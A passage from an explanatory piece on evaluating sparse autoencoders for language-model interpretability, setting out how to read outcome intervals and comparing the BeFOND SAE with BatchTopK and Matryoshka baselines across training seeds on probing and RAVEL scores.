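Before comparing new SAEs, it also helps to score a public SAE that already has published results. Chanin did this with a Gemma Scope SAE and got within 0.012 of the official scores on everything he compared except SCR with 500 zeroed latents, which was 0.042 lower. A bigger mismatch on the main score would suggest a fault in the evaluation.

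### What each outcome permits

The result depends on whether the objective met its aim and where the interval for the change in the external score lies. The score is up if the whole interval is above zero, flat if the interval includes zero but lies entirely below the smallest worthwhile gain, and undecided if the interval includes both zero and that gain.

| Aim met? | External score | Conclusion |
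|---|---|---|
| Yes | Up | The objective raised this score under the tested conditions |
| Yes | Flat | Meeting the aim did not bring a worthwhile gain on this score |
| Yes | Undecided | The aim is achievable, but its effect on this score is unknown |
| No | Up | The objective helped, but not in the way its developer proposed |
| No | Flat | This version of the objective is not useful for this score, and the idea behind it is untested |
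| No | Undecided | The test supports no conclusion about the idea or the score |

The conclusions in the "flat" rows hold only if the positive control succeeded. The "up" rows need a check on L0 and reconstruction, because a change in either could have raised the score as a side effect. An interval that lies between zero and the smallest worthwhile gain means the improvement is real but too small to matter, as in the ten-pair version of the invented example. If the whole interval is below zero, the objective has lowered the score.

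By these rules, the DPSAE's sparse probing result is undecided, because a researcher can't calculate the required interval from a single pair.

### BeFOND's results over several seeds

BeFOND, an SAE that Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is a useful example because its results include standard deviations over training seeds. It updates its latents several times for each token instead of computing them with an encoder. During these updates, latents with overlapping directions suppress one another until the best explanation of the activation remains. It learns its decoder with a natural gradient, which adjusts the size of each update so that rare latents can learn about as fast as common ones.

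Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND with three seeds and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka baselines with five. They trained each SAE on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares BeFOND with whichever baseline scored higher. The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, which are rounded.

| Score | Width | BeFOND | Baseline | Difference | 95% interval |
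|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1 latent | 16,000 | 0.771 ± 0.004 | 0.768 ± 0.003 (Matryoshka) | +0.003 | −0.005 to +0.011 |
| Accuracy, 1 latent | 524,000 | 0.789 ± 0.002 | 0.774 ± 0.002 (Matryoshka) | +0.015 | +0.011 to +0.019 |
| Accuracy, 5 latents | 524,000 | 0.817 ± 0.001 | 0.814 ± 0.003 (BatchTopK) | +0.003 | −0.001 to +0.007 |
| AUC, 1 latent | 16,000 | 0.781 ± 0.004 | 0.798 ± 0.003 (BatchTopK) | −0.017 | −0.025 to −0.009 |
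| RAVEL | 16,000 | 0.786 ± 0.002 | 0.731 ± 0.003 (Matryoshka) | +0.055 | +0.051 to +0.059 |

The seeds show which results are strong and which are weak. BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is far too large to be luck, and so is its lead on one-latent accuracy at the largest width. Its small lead in accuracy at a width of 16,000 could easily be chance.

The AUC row shows why it matters to choose the score in advance. It uses the same SAEs and the same 113 tasks as the first row, but BeFOND is clearly worse. One possible reason is that BeFOND sets any latent with a probability of 0.5 or less to zero. Many examples then have the same value, which makes them harder to rank, and AUC measures ranking. Reporting only accuracy could give the opposite impression of BeFOND at this width from reporting only AUC.

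The comparison falls short of the procedure in three ways. The runs were not paired, since BeFOND used seeds 0 to 2 and the baselines used seeds 1 to 5. The baselines are reported at the better of two target L0 values, chosen separately for probing and RAVEL, but the results table gives no L0 for BeFOND. Sparsity could therefore explain part of the difference in scores, although BatchTopK's RAVEL score at the largest width changed by only 0.001 between its two targets. The learning rate also fell steadily during most of BeFOND's training but stayed constant for the baselines, which may have put the baselines at a disadvantage.

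BeFOND also used more computing time, taking 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. The Gemma Scope SAEs help show whether longer training could have closed the gap. At a width of 524,000, the best of them scored 0.774 on one-latent accuracy and 0.756 on RAVEL after 8 billion tokens, below BeFOND's 0.789 and 0.827. At a width of 65,000, however, the best Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.779 on one-latent accuracy, slightly above BeFOND's 0.776.

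Even the clear gains can't be credited to the objective, because BeFOND also changes how the SAE infers its latents and how it learns. Another baseline also infers its latents step by step under a similar probabilistic objective, but trains its decoder with Adam, a standard optimiser. At the largest width, it scored 0.751 on one-latent accuracy and 0.685 on RAVEL, below the ordinary SAEs on both. This suggests that BeFOND's gains come mainly from its inference and learning rules, although the two methods also differ in their settings.
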